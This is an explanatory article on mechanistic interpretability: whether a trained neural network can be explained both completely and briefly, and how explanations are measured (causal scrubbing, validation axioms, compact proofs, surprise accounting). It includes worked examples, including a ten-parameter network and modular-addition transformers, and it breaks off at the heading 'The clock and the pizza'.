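# Can neural networks be fully and briefly explained, and what justifies using them?

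## What would count as a full and brief explanation of a neural network?

A neural network is a computer model that turns an input into an output through many simple arithmetic steps. Neural networks recognise objects in photographs, predict the shapes of proteins and play Go, and every current chatbot is built on one. Each network contains adjustable numbers, from a few thousand in small research models to trillions in the largest, which an automatic procedure called training sets from data. Engineers can therefore build a network that works without knowing how it works. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to find out what the parts inside a network compute. Nobody knows yet whether they can produce an explanation that leaves nothing out and is still short enough to read. The question also matters in practice, because in some uses a simpler model that people can read might work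 just as well.

### How a network computes and learns

A network receives its input as a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each point in a photograph. Its working unit is the neuron. A neuron multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and applies a fixed non-linear function to the sum. One common function keeps positive sums and replaces negative ones with zero, so that the neuron's output, its activation, is

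a = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b).

Neurons are arranged in layers. The activations of one layer are the inputs to the next, and the last layer produces the result. For a photograph, the result might be one score for "cat" and another for "dog". Without the non-linear step, any stack of layers would reduce to a single weighted sum. The weights w and constants b are the network's parameters.

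Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, list what goes into training: an architecture, meaning the arrangement of neurons and layers; a set of data; a task, in the form of a loss function L that measures how badly the network does on the data; and a learning rule. The usual rule is gradient descent. It starts from random parameters θ and repeats the update

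θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η∇L(θ(t)).

The gradient ∇L contains one slope for each parameter, the rate at which the loss would rise if that parameter increased slightly. The update moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and the learning rate η sets the size of the step. An algorithm called backpropagation computes all the slopes in one pass from the last layer back to the first. After many thousands of updates, the loss is low and the parameters have whatever values the updates produced.

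Simon and colleagues stress that an experimenter can record every weight, activation and gradient in a neural network, and they attribute the difficulty of understanding it to its complexity rather than to anything being hidden. But a complete record doesn't by itself provide understanding. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, observe that researchers have all the weights of an image classifier and still cannot say how it tells a cat from a dog, except by pointing to the numbers. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, compare this to a physicist who could measure and move every atom at will but would still have to work out why the weather behaves as it does. A single weight means little by itself because its effect depends on the weights before and after it.

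### What there is to explain

An explanation of a neural network may cover its learning procedure, its learned parameters or its resulting behaviour. The learning procedure is a short program that people wrote. The parameters are the numbers it produces, together with the computation they carry out. The behaviour is which output the network gives for each input. Knowing one of these does not necessarily mean knowing the others. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write that engineers specify how models learn but not what they learn. They add that two models with identical input-output behaviour may carry out radically different computations, one robust and the other a brittle shortcut.

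Two explanations of a neural network are always available, but neither is useful. The first is the list of its weights, which is complete because every output can be computed from it, but is as long as the network itself. The second is that the network was trained to minimise error, which is short and true but doesn't distinguish it from any other network trained in the same way. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example for a network's parts, where describing a component as "a mathematical function" is valid but trivial. A useful explanation has to be shorter than the list of weights and more specific than the training objective.

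In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small networks to classify strings of up to forty round brackets as True or False. Two rules fitted the training data equally well. Under the counting rule, a string is True if it has as many opening as closing brackets. The nesting rule also requires each closing bracket to have an earlier opening bracket to close. The training data excluded every string on which the rules differ, such as "))((", and all 270 networks reached at least 99% accuracy on new strings of the kind used in training. On the excluded strings, some networks followed the counting rule, others followed the nesting rule, and a few used only the first bracket.

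Suppose someone has examined the inside of a network and confirmed that it counts the two kinds of bracket in a string. The behaviour to be explained is its output on every string of up to forty brackets. An explanation is *faithful* if it describes the steps the network actually carries out. It is *complete* if it accounts for all of the behaviour, by some stated measure (researchers have proposed several numerical ones). It is *compact* if it is short. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, distinguish several meanings of shortness, including the number of entities an explanation posits, its length in bits, and the length of the shortest program that could generate it. An explanation is *graspable* if a person can follow it and use it to work out what the network will do. A compact explanation may not be graspable, just as a zip file is smaller than the original but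 no easier to understand.

Each property can occur without the other three:

| Candidate explanation of the counting network | Faithful | Complete | Compact | Graspable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A print-out of half its weights | yes | no | no | no |
| A table of its output on every possible string | no | yes | no | no |
| The nesting rule, as a few bytes of machine code | no | no | yes | no |
| A hundred-page illustrated course on the nesting rule | no | no | no | yes |
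| "It tallies opening and closing brackets and outputs True if the tallies match" | yes | yes | yes | yes |

The table of outputs would need more than a trillion rows for the forty-bracket strings alone.

Real explanations tend to fail less obviously. "It checks nesting" is short and clear, and it correctly predicts the network's output on every string of the kind used in training, so a researcher who tested only such strings would accept it, even though it fails on "))((". For this reason, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats a mechanistic explanation as always relative to a behaviour, a range of inputs and how often each input occurs. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) likewise ask researchers to state precisely what they want to explain. They also propose testing the choice of unit, whether a single neuron or a circuit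 of many, as a hypothesis, because a method can return tidy results at one level even if the computation is not organised at that level.

Good prediction does not guarantee faithfulness either. Li and colleagues found that some attention heads marked the places where nesting broke down. These heads are components that control which parts of the input a network draws on. Networks with such heads usually followed the nesting rule on new strings, so the heads were useful for predicting behavior. But when the researchers disabled them, they found that some types had hindered networks from following the rule.

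Explaining one output is also different from explaining the whole input-output behaviour. Suppose a network outputs False for "(()". "Because there are two opening brackets and only one closing bracket" is a fair explanation of that output, whether the network counts brackets or checks nesting. Even a thousand such explanations, all for strings like those in the training data, would not settle which rule the network follows. Gauderis and colleagues contrast asking why a model made a particular decision with asking how it solves a general class of problems. Someone refused a loan may need only an answer to the first question, but someone deciding whether to install the model needs an answer to the second.

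### The recipe as the explanation

Lillicrap and Kording think that researchers who want a compact description of a neural network should look to its architecture, loss function and learning rule, together with a pointer to the data, rather than to its weights. Students understand the fewer than 100 lines of code that define a network that can learn to recognise objects, but nobody understands the millions of weights in the trained network.

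Lillicrap and Kording base their argument on how far a skill can be compressed. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules never loses. Go has no known equivalent. Authors have long tried to distil it into instruction books, largely without success, and a player who knows any small set of rules could still improve a great deal by learning more. Lillicrap and Kording expect object recognition to resemble Go, because the world is full of particular facts that can't be derived from simpler ones. For example, a system that knows about balloons has to store the facts that they are made of rubber or foil and that children and clowns tend to hold them. They also cite compression experiments in which networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, could not readily be reduced below about 100,000 parameters, and the compressed versions were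 no more readable than the originals. This argument is better than saying that a terabyte-sized model is too big to summarise, because size alone is weak evidence of complexity. *On Simplicity and Complexity in the Brave New World of Large-Scale Neuroscience* (2015) describes a simulated network of 5,000 neurons whose activity stays within six dimensions because of how the neurons are connected. However, that network is linear, which makes it much simpler than an image classifier.

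The recipe is short partly because it leaves out the data, which supplies most of the information in the trained network. Lillicrap and Kording acknowledge that someone who heard every image and label read aloud would not meaningfully understand the whole. They also allow that somebody may one day find an intermediate language that describes trained networks compactly, so their claim is about the best understanding available and does not prove that no other is possible.

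A more serious problem is that the recipe does not determine what this particular network will do on a new input, which is usually what its users want to know. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, trained 100 copies of the language model BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies differed only in the random starting weights of a final classifying layer and in the order of the training examples. All of them scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on the ordinary test, but their accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2% when the second sentence swapped the subject and object of the first (if the doctor visited the lawyer, it does not follow that the lawyer visited the doctor). The bracket networks with two or three layers also varied, and could end up with either rule depending on the training settings and the random seed, the number that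 fixes the random choices in training. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) reports a gap of 83 percentage points between the best and worst of ten seeds in certified robustness, the share of inputs for which a proof guarantees that small changes will not alter the output.

The shortest program that produces something can be a poor explanation of it. For example, adding the random seed and the order of the examples to the training recipe would, in principle, fix every weight. But the only general way to get a prediction from that recipe is to run the whole training and then run the network, so the recipe helps the reader no more than the list of weights does.

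Simon and colleagues defend a current, more modest form of the view. They expect a "mechanics" of learning that predicts coarse statistics of training and performance, much as physics describes a gas without following each molecule. They say such a theory should not try to describe everything. It could explain why certain kinds of networks come to perform well. They look to a partnership with mechanistic interpretability, which they liken to biology, to explain the inner workings of trained networks.

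### Mechanistic explanations and the hope behind them

Ayonrinde and Jaburi define a mechanistic explanation by four requirements. It must be *model-level*, explaining the network itself rather than the surrounding software that feeds it prompts or picks from its outputs. It must be *ontic*, referring to things really present in the network rather than convenient fictions. It must be *causal-mechanistic*, tracing an unbroken chain of causes from input to output rather than a correlation. And it must be *falsifiable*. They also define faithfulness in a testable way. If an explanation predicts intermediate values sᵢ at layer i, where the network's activations are xᵢ, the explanation is faithful over a given distribution of inputs to the extent that sᵢ closely matches xᵢ at every layer. For the counting network, the tallies should be present where the explanation places them, and changing them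 should change the output.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi tie understanding to compression, so brevity matters even though it is not one of the four requirements. The right amount of compression depends on the reader. Someone who wants to steer a model roughly can use a coarser account than someone who has to guarantee its safety, and how easy an account is to follow depends on the concepts the reader already has.

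Ayonrinde and Jaburi's main worry is that a network may use concepts that people lack. Good teaching could convey some of these, but others might be what they call alien concepts, which are important to the computation but impossible to translate into human terms. Their Principle of Explanatory Optimism is the conjecture that alien concepts are not a great obstacle. In its strong form, people can understand *everything* important for the behaviour of a suitable class of intelligences, given enough time and good tools, and in its weak form they can understand *most* of it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi do not define the class. They say they argue only for the conjecture's importance, not for its truth. In their view, if even the weak form is false, mechanistic interpretability cannot achieve its aims.

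Gauderis and colleagues propose a method that does not assume a full and brief explanation exists. They would rewrite a network into simpler parts that together compute the same function, using a measure of simplicity that favours the structures people usually find readable. If no such rewriting exists for some network, they take that as a sign that the network has no full and brief explanation. But a failed search could also mean that the search was poor, so a negative result would be hard to interpret.

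Interpretable models differ from neural networks in whether people can read them, not in whether they are learned from data. Decision trees and linear models are the standard examples of interpretable models, and Gauderis and colleagues attribute their transparency to an explicit structure that permits direct and complete interpretation. Yet an optimisation procedure usually fits these models to data too. For example, a hospital might use a table that gives two points for age over 75 and three for low blood pressure, where an optimiser run on patient records set every point value. The staff did not choose those values, just as engineers do not choose a network's weights, but they can read the entire rule and work out a patient's score by hand. They could not do this if the table had ten thousand rows, so readability is a matter of degree.

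## How can one measure whether an explanation is complete?

Completeness is a matter of degree, and people easily overrate plausible explanations. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point to two published explanations of the same network that both seemed valid but describe contradictory mechanisms. According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2026), common methods can produce plausible explanations even for networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. Researchers have therefore proposed numerical measures of how much of a network's behaviour an explanation accounts for. The weakest measures test the explanation on a sample of inputs, and the strictest also count how much the explanation assumes.

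### Removing the parts that should not matter

If an explanation is right, the network should work without the parts that the explanation leaves out. Ablation tests this by disabling those parts, running the network on a set of examples and measuring how much of its performance remains. Zero ablation sets a part's activations to zero, and mean ablation sets them to their average over the data. Resampling ablation replaces them with that part's activations on another, randomly chosen input.

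Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) argues for resampling. A network may depend on a part always producing values of a certain size, even if those values carry no relevant information about the input. Setting them to zero or to the average can push the network into states that never occur in normal use, and its performance may rise or fall for reasons unrelated to the explanation. Resampling substitutes random values that keep the usual spread and breaks only their link with the current input.

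Causal scrubbing extends the test to the parts that the explanation does use. The researcher writes the explanation as a diagram of steps and matches each step to a part of the network. Suppose the network receives three numbers. According to the explanation, part A checks whether the first number exceeds 3, part B checks whether the second does, and part D combines the two results with "or". The first number exceeds 3 both in (5, 6, 7) and in (8, 0, 4), so A's activation on one input should serve equally well on the other, and the procedure swaps them. It also gives A random second and third numbers, which A should ignore. Working back from the output, the procedure makes every kind of swap that the explanation permits, all at once, and averages the loss over many random rounds. The score is

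loss recovered = (L_random − L_scrubbed) / (L_random − L_model),

where L_model is the loss of the intact network, L_scrubbed is its loss after the swaps, and L_random is its loss when the correct answers are shuffled among the inputs. A score of 100% means that the swaps did no damage on average.

Redwood Research applied the method to a small transformer, the type of network behind current language models, that judges whether a string of brackets is balanced. Its researchers proposed that two attention heads check that the string has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets and starts with an opening one, while a third checks the nesting. This explanation recovered 88% of the loss when it included detail about how the first two heads work, 84% with detail about the third head instead, and 72% with both. More specific explanations permit more swaps and so have more chances to fail.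 Redwood also tested explanations of induction, in which a language model that has seen "AB" earlier in a text predicts "B" after the next "A". A simple account of the heads responsible recovered only 35% of the loss, and a much more elaborate one recovered 86%. Buck Shlegeris, one of the researchers, later wrote that such results led the team to give up interpretability research within months. He suspects that part of the reason few others adopted the test is that it makes their explanations look bad.

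A low score is good evidence that something is missing, but a high score is weaker evidence that nothing is. *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* gives an example in which errors cancel. A network should add up a list of whole numbers, the last of which is always −1 or 1. It adds them correctly but then adds 2, so it is always wrong by exactly 2. Now take the false explanation that the network ignores the last number. The test replaces that number with a random one:

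- Half the time the new number equals the old one, and the error is still 2.
- A quarter of the time −1 replaces 1, which cancels the extra 2, and the error is 0.
- A quarter of the time 1 replaces −1, and the error is 4.

The average error is still 2, so the false explanation scores 100%. The researchers recommend looking at each input separately, which would have shown that the explanation is false.

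A false explanation can even make a network look better than it is. The appendix to *Causal scrubbing* describes a guessing game in which the network cannot work out the answers, which are 0 or 1. A right guess earns 2 points in easy rounds and 10 in hard ones, while a wrong guess loses 1 point in easy rounds and 20 in hard ones. The network therefore guesses in easy rounds and answers "I don't know" in hard ones, which scores 0. Suppose the
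 explanation being tested is that the network gives the correct answer in hard rounds, which is false. The test may then swap a hard round whose answer is 1 with an easy round in which the network guessed 1. The network now appears to answer correctly in half of the hard rounds, and its average score rises from 0.25 points to about 2.6.

Even an explanation that matches a network's output on every input can be incomplete. In the discussion below the appendix, one reply describes a network with three parts that compute sin(x), sin(x) and −sin(x). Their sum is sin(x), so an explanation that mentions only the first part matches every output but omits the other two parts. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* describes a related problem with removing parts one at a time. If either of two parts is enough to produce an effect, removing just one changes nothing, so an experimenter will conclude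 that neither matters.

The result of causal scrubbing also depends on the examples used, because the method cannot distinguish between two properties that always occur together in the data, such as equal counts and correct nesting in the training strings of Li and colleagues.

### Checking every step

Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, ask for evidence about the intermediate steps as well as the output. They divide the network into consecutive components and require the explanation to have the same number of steps. They also require two translations at each point. One, α, turns the network's activations into the symbols that the explanation uses, and the other, γ, turns those symbols back into activations. An explanation must then satisfy four axioms:

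1. *Prefix equivalence.* Running the explanation from the beginning up to any step gives the same symbols as α gives for the network at that point.
2. *Component equivalence.* Each single step does the same, starting from the network's own state just before it.
3. *Prefix replaceability.* Replacing the first few components of the network with the first few steps of the explanation leaves the final output unchanged.
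4. *Component replaceability.* Replacing any one component with its step leaves the final output unchanged.

Each axiom must hold on at least a fraction 1 − ε of the inputs, and the researchers estimate ε from test data. The first and third axioms don't follow from the other two with the same ε, because errors can add up. If each of twenty steps is wrong on a different 5% of the inputs, the whole chain may be wrong on every input.

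Palumbo and colleagues applied the axioms to a transformer that determines whether a logical formula with five true-or-false variables can be made true. They found that the first half of the network groups the symbols into clauses. In the second half, 34 neurons evaluate the formula under different assignments of true and false, and the network outputs yes if any of these neurons is active. The researchers described the neurons in two ways. In the simpler description, a neuron switches on if any assignment on its list makes the formula true. The other description uses decision trees, which also allow some assignments to switch a neuron off.

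The simpler description did better on the final output (an ε of 0.3%, compared with 1.3%) but worse on the state of the 34 neurons (31%, compared with 18%). A researcher who tested only outputs would therefore have chosen the description that is less faithful to the network's internals.

The axioms let the researcher choose the translations, and this choice can greatly affect how well an explanation matches the network. For a network that adds two numbers and gives the remainder after division by 113, an earlier explanation matched perfectly when the researchers treated internal states as equal if they had the same effect later. When they instead rounded one intermediate result to one decimal place, ε rose to 1, the worst possible value. Palumbo and colleagues consider their axioms necessary but perhaps not sufficient, and they do not try to formalise whether a person can read the explanation.

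### Compact proofs

Tests on sampled inputs can miss rare failures, whereas a proof about the network's accuracy accounts for every possible input. The obvious proof is to run the network on all of them, but this takes very long and doesn't explain how the network works. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) asked whether understanding a network makes a shorter proof possible.

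Their main task was max-of-4, in which the network receives four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and must output the largest. There are 64⁴, or about 17 million, possible sequences. The researchers trained 151 small transformers, each with a single attention head, which reached an average accuracy of 99.92%. In all of them, the head gives more weight to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. Increasing a number by 1 multiplies its weight by about 3.4, so the largest number usually dominates the result.

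A proof in this setting has two parts. One is a calculation that takes the network's weights and returns a number b. The other is a general argument that, for any network of this design, b is never higher than the true accuracy. The argument is short by comparison, so the researchers measure the length of a proof by the number of arithmetic operations in the calculation. A good proof is short and also *tight*, meaning that b is close to the true accuracy. They compared 102 proof strategies, including these:

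| Proof | Operations (approx.) | Proven accuracy (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force: run every sequence | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Cubic | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic, without an averaging trick | 2 million | 34.9% |

The cubic proof uses the fact that the attention head outputs a weighted average. Roughly, if no single smaller number can outweigh the largest one, however often it appears, then no mixture of smaller numbers can. So it is enough to check sequences that contain at most three different numbers: the largest, the last (where the network gives its answer) and one other. The proof is called cubic because the work grows with the cube of the number of possible values. It is about four million times shorter than brute force, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five percentage points lower.

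The sub-cubic proofs also use the finding that attention depends almost entirely on the size of the number attended to, so they can treat all sufficiently small numbers together instead of one by one. The averaging trick in the table relies on a similar finding, that some quantities in the network barely change with one of the inputs. The proof can therefore use their average and allow for the worst case only in the small remainder. This doubles the proven accuracy with about the same amount of computation.

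The saving in compute is much larger for longer sequences. For max-of-20, brute force would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations, which Gross and colleagues estimate is 2⁷⁰ times the compute used to train GPT-3, a large language model from 2020. The cubic proof took under two minutes and guaranteed an accuracy of 88.4% on average.

Gross and colleagues also measured how much each proof leaves unexplained, by counting the free parameters still needed to describe the network's behaviour if the proof's assumptions about its structure hold. The count falls from about a billion for the brute-force proof to about 16,000 for the cubic proof and 8,000 for the sub-cubic one. Faithfulness also mattered, since proofs that treat attention as depending only on size gave tighter bounds for networks in which this was more nearly true, even when the proofs were equally long. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compared several kinds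 of mechanistic explanation and found compact proofs promising, because they take many qualities of a good explanation into account together.

But a proof has to assume the worst about everything it doesn't explain. An ordinary ablation replaces the unexplained parts with zeros or random values, while a proof replaces them with the most harmful values possible, which Gross and colleagues call *pessimal ablation*. This becomes a serious problem when small errors combine. Suppose a calculation contains a hundred unexplained errors, each of size 0.01 and equally likely to be positive or negative. They mostly cancel, and their sum is typically around 0.1, but a proof that cannot rule out that they all have the same sign has to allow for a sum of 1.

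This happened even in the max-of-4 networks. The dependence of attention on size is about 620 times stronger than the next strongest pattern, so ignoring the rest does little harm in practice. But the network computes attention by multiplying several matrices, and the shortest proofs avoid the full multiplication by approximating each matrix separately and allowing for the worst way the errors could combine. This allowance was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, so the proofs guaranteed practically nothing. Gross and colleagues suspect that in many networks there is no short, readable reason why such noise stays small.

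The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that funded this work, thinks that the problem rules out proofs for large networks. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* compares the situation to the digits of π. Nobody has proved that a tenth of them are zeros, but it is reasonable to expect so because nobody has found any pattern in them. ARC would similarly let an explanation of a network assume that unexplained parts are unrelated until someone points out a relation between them. An explanation of this kind for the max-of-K network gave estimates much closer to the true accuracy than the proven bounds were. However, unlike a proven bound, such an estimate can be wrong.

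### Two yardsticks for an estimate

In ARC's *AlgZoo*, a collection of very small networks for testing such methods, an explanation amounts to a *mechanistic estimate* of how well a network performs, which must be deduced from the network's structure rather than inferred from examples. ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", but a 2026 overview of its research gives the working rule that one should never assume unseen behaviour resembles observed behaviour.

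ARC's *Competing with sampling* gives an example of how mechanistic estimation differs from sampling. Suppose a rough analysis suggests that a network's average output over 2ⁿ possible inputs is 0, but the network outputs 1 on each of a hundred inputs that someone tries. Sampling would put the average at 1. A mechanistic estimate would be only 100/2ⁿ, because the hundred results are not evidence about the other inputs unless something in the network's structure connects them. The estimate would reach 1 only with an explanation of why the network always outputs 1.

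The first measure is squared error for a given amount of compute. Running a network on N random inputs and averaging the results gives an expected squared error of σ²/N, where σ² is the variance of the output. A mechanistic estimate passes if its squared error is no larger for the same compute. A single estimate could be close by luck, so ARC averages over many versions of the network, made by adding noise to the weights or by training with different random seeds. ARC also requires the same explanation to give good estimates for a whole family of questions, drawn at random, because an explanation could otherwise simply contain the right answer.

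Beating sampling is hard because sampling works equally well on networks that nobody understands. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports a method that does so without running the network, but the networks had many neurons per layer and random weights. AIcrowd, which runs a public contest on the problem with ARC, notes that such methods break down as the number of layers grows, and describes trained networks as a remarkably hard goal. ARC also allows a passing explanation to be as long as the network and just as incomprehensible to a person, so this test measures completeness without requiring the explanation to be short or understandable.

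The second yardstick, surprise accounting, does take account of what the explanation costs. An event that one expected with probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits of surprise, so a fair coin that lands heads carries one bit. ARC adds two amounts:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise that remains given the explanation.

The first term counts the coincidences that the explanation identifies but doesn't account for. The second measures how unlikely the network's performance would still seem to someone who knew the explanation. The terms correspond roughly to the length and tightness of a proof, but both are in bits, so it makes sense to add them.

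ARC's example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight true-or-false inputs. It outputs TRUE for all 256 combinations of inputs. With no explanation, each output could equally well have been FALSE, so the total is 256 bits. Someone may then notice that the last gate is an OR, which outputs TRUE three quarters of the time on random inputs. This observation takes 1 bit and leaves 256 × log₂(1/0.75), or about 106 bits, of surprise, for a total of about 107. The lower half of the circuit also always computes the opposite of the upper half, which takes 22 more bits to check, one for each matching pair of gates or wires. The final gate therefore computes "X or not X", which is always true, so no surprise remains and the total is 23 bits.

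These figures depend on what one expects by default. Counting the OR gate as 1 bit assumes that each gate was equally likely to be an AND or an OR, and there is no agreed general rule for choosing such assumptions. However, the method handles tables of outputs sensibly. If a network has memorised unrelated facts and no explanation has a lower total than a table of them, ARC accepts the table as good enough.

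ARC also uses surprise accounting to decide when an explanation is complete. If only one in 2ᵏ random settings of the weights would perform as well as the trained network, training has supplied about k bits of optimisation. ARC says that it has a *full understanding* of the network when the total surprise is no larger than this number of bits. A larger total would mean that the explanation misses a common cause behind an apparent coincidence.

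### A ten-parameter network worked in full

The smallest network that ARC has analysed in this way is M(2,2). It receives two numbers, x₀ and then x₁, and outputs the position of the second largest, which is the smaller of the two. It has two hidden neurons, whose activations h and k start at zero. At each step, the network computes new activations from the old ones and the next number. After the second step, it computes a score for each position and outputs the position with the higher score. Two weights connect the input to the neurons, four connect the neurons to each other, and four connect them to the scores.

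The first move is to rescale. The function max(0, z) has the property that doubling z doubles the result, provided z is positive, and the same holds for any other positive factor. One can therefore divide all the weights into a neuron from other sources by a positive number and multiply the weights out of it by the same number without changing what the network computes. (A neuron's weight on its own previous activation stays as it is.) ARC uses this freedom to turn the two input weights into +1 and −1. After the first number, the activations are then

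h = max(0, x₀) and k = max(0, −x₀),

and after the second they are

h′ = max(0, x₁ − ph + qk) and k′ = max(0, −x₁ + rh − sk).

In the trained network, p and s lie between 0 and 1, while q and r are at least 1. The score for position 1 minus the score for position 0 is

Δ = Vk′ − Uh′,

where U and V are positive. The network is right if Δ is positive when x₀ is larger and negative when x₁ is larger.

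If p, q, r and s were exactly 1, the activations would be h′ = max(0, x₁ − x₀) and k′ = max(0, x₀ − x₁). One neuron would measure how far the second number exceeds the first, and the other would measure the reverse. With U = V = 2, this gives Δ = 2(x₀ − x₁), which always has the right sign. ARC built such a network by hand, and its accuracy is exactly 100%. The trained network's weights are not exactly 1, so this argument alone does not explain why it still works.

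Each neuron is either at zero or follows a straight-line formula, so Δ is made of linear pieces. On a plane with x₀ and x₁ as axes, the pieces are six wedges that meet at the origin:

| Region | Δ |
|---|---|
| x₀ > 0, x₁ below px₀ | V(rx₀ − x₁) |
| x₀ > 0, x₁ between px₀ and rx₀ | (Up + Vr)x₀ − (U + V)x₁ |
| x₀ > 0, x₁ above rx₀ | U(px₀ − x₁) |
| x₀ < 0, x₁ above sx₀ | U(qx₀ − x₁) |
| x₀ < 0, x₁ between qx₀ and sx₀ | (Uq + Vs)x₀ − (U + V)x₁ |
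| x₀ < 0, x₁ below qx₀ | V(sx₀ − x₁) |

The network is always right in four of the wedges. In the first row, for example, x₁ is less than px₀ and so less than x₀. Since r is at least 1, rx₀ − x₁ is positive, and Δ has the right sign. The other two wedges, in the second and fifth rows, contain the line x₀ = x₁, where the correct answer changes. The network is right in these wedges if the two coefficients are equal, because Δ is then a positive multiple of x₀ − x₁. ARC found that the coefficients are equal to within about 1 part in 2¹¹ (2,048).

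The error rate can be calculated from the small mismatch. The network changes its answer along a line slightly tilted from x₀ = x₁, and it is wrong only for points between the two lines. ARC draws both numbers from the same bell curve centred on zero, so every direction from the origin is equally likely, and the error rate is the share of the full circle that lies between the lines. The lines form two wedges, each with an angle of about half of 1/2¹¹ radians. These angles add up to about 1/2¹¹ radians out of 2π, so the error rate is about 1 in 2π × 2¹¹, or 1 in 13,000. This is very close to the rate ARC measured by running the network. The calculation takes a few operations, whereas sampling would need tens of thousands of runs for the same precision, so the explanation easily meets the first yardstick.

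For surprise accounting, rescaling costs nothing, because it works for any weights. The algebra that leads to the six wedges costs nothing either, once the signs and sizes of the weights are known. ARC counts the remaining checks as follows:

- the signs of all 10 weights, and whether each of the 4 weights between the hidden neurons is larger or smaller than 1 in size: 14 bits;
- which coefficient is larger in each of the 4 outer wedges: 4 bits;
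- the near-equality of the coefficients in the 2 wedges around the line, at 11 bits each: 22 bits.

The calculation of the error rate is essentially exact, so it leaves almost no surprise, and the total is 14 + 4 + 22 = 40 bits. (The 4 bits look redundant, since the comparisons with 1 already settle which coefficient is larger, but leaving them out would only lower the total.) ARC judges that 40 bits plausibly matches the optimisation that went into the network, because training probably had to make the coefficients nearly equal, so it is fairly comfortable calling this a full understanding. The weakness of this comparison is that ARC did not measure how many bits training supplied.

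The method checks the linear pieces one by one, which is feasible only because there are six. The number of pieces grows exponentially with a network's depth. For a network like M(2,2), each further number in the sequence adds a layer of computation. If each one doubled the number of pieces, a network of the same width that reads 22 numbers would have more than six million pieces but only 50 weights. At 32 bits per weight, those weights hold 1,600 bits, and training cannot have supplied more optimisation than that. Even at one bit per piece, checking every piece would require thousands of times as much surprise as the criterion allows. It would also take far more computing than sampling, so the explanation would fail by both measures even though every step in it was correct. ARC made some progress with a 32-parameter network by using approximate symmetries to treat many pieces together, but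 it has not managed this for one with 432 parameters.

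## Has any trained network been explained completely?

M(2,2) comes closest, but it has only ten parameters and only compares two numbers. Researchers have announced complete explanations of larger networks that add numbers on a circle or combine permutations. These tasks suit attempts at a complete explanation because mathematicians understand them fully and an experimenter can try every possible input. But later researchers found that each explanation had left something out.

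### Adding numbers on a circle

The best-known case is a network trained on modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock, where 9 + 5 = 2. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add this way with 113 numbers instead of 12. The network receives two numbers a and b from 0 to 112 and gives a score to each of the 113 possible answers. It has four attention heads, a layer of 512 neurons and more than 200,000 parameters. Its training data contained 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon memorised these pairs but failed on the others. After about 10,000 passes through the data, it began to get nearly all the others right too, a delayed generalisation that researchers call grokking.

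The trained network adds angles. For each number a it stores cos(wa) and sin(wa), the coordinates of a point on a circle, where w is a whole multiple of 2π/113. It then combines the two angles as in school trigonometry:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

The score for a candidate answer c is

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc).

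This reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the correct answer. This holds even when a + b goes past 113, because a full turn leads back to the same point.

On an ordinary clock, each hour is 30°, so 9 is at 270° and 5 is at 150°. The cosine and sine are 0 and −1 for 9, and −0.87 and 0.5 for 5. For the sum, the identities give a cosine of 0 × (−0.87) − (−1) × 0.5 = 0.5 and a sine of (−1) × (−0.87) + 0 × 0.5 = 0.87. These are the cosine and sine of 60°, which is 2 o'clock. The answer 2 scores 1, its neighbours 1 and 3 score 0.87, and 8, on the opposite side, scores −1.

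With 113 numbers on the circle, the best wrong answer scores 0.998, too close to the correct answer's score of 1. The network therefore uses five circles, on which w is 14, 35, 41, 42 or 52 times 2π/113, and adds up the scores. On the circle for 14, an answer that is wrong by 8 scores almost as high as the correct one, because 14 × 8 = 112 is one step short of a full turn. But if all five circles count equally, that answer scores only 1.4 in total, while the correct one scores 5.

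Nanda and colleagues supported this account with measurements. Of the 56 possible frequencies, only six were noticeably present in the numbers the network stores for its inputs, and later parts of the network used five of them. A weighted sum of the five cosines explained 95% of the variance in the output scores. Most neurons (433 of 512) closely followed a formula that involves one frequency, and replacing their activations with the formula's values raised the loss by only 3%. Deleting any of the five frequencies from the output seriously harmed performance, but deleting everything else lowered the loss by 70%. The part of the output that the account doesn't cover therefore seems to be noise that slightly harms performance.

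The account also helped explain how the network learned. Nanda and colleagues tracked the five frequencies through training and found that the circuit formed between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes, while performance on new pairs was still poor. The sudden improvement came afterwards, as the network lost its memorised answers.

However, the account does not explain a middle step. The identities require products such as cos(wa)cos(wb), but a neuron only adds its inputs and replaces negative sums with zero. Nanda and colleagues showed that the neurons' activations contained the right quantities, but not how the neurons produced them.

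### The clock and the pizza

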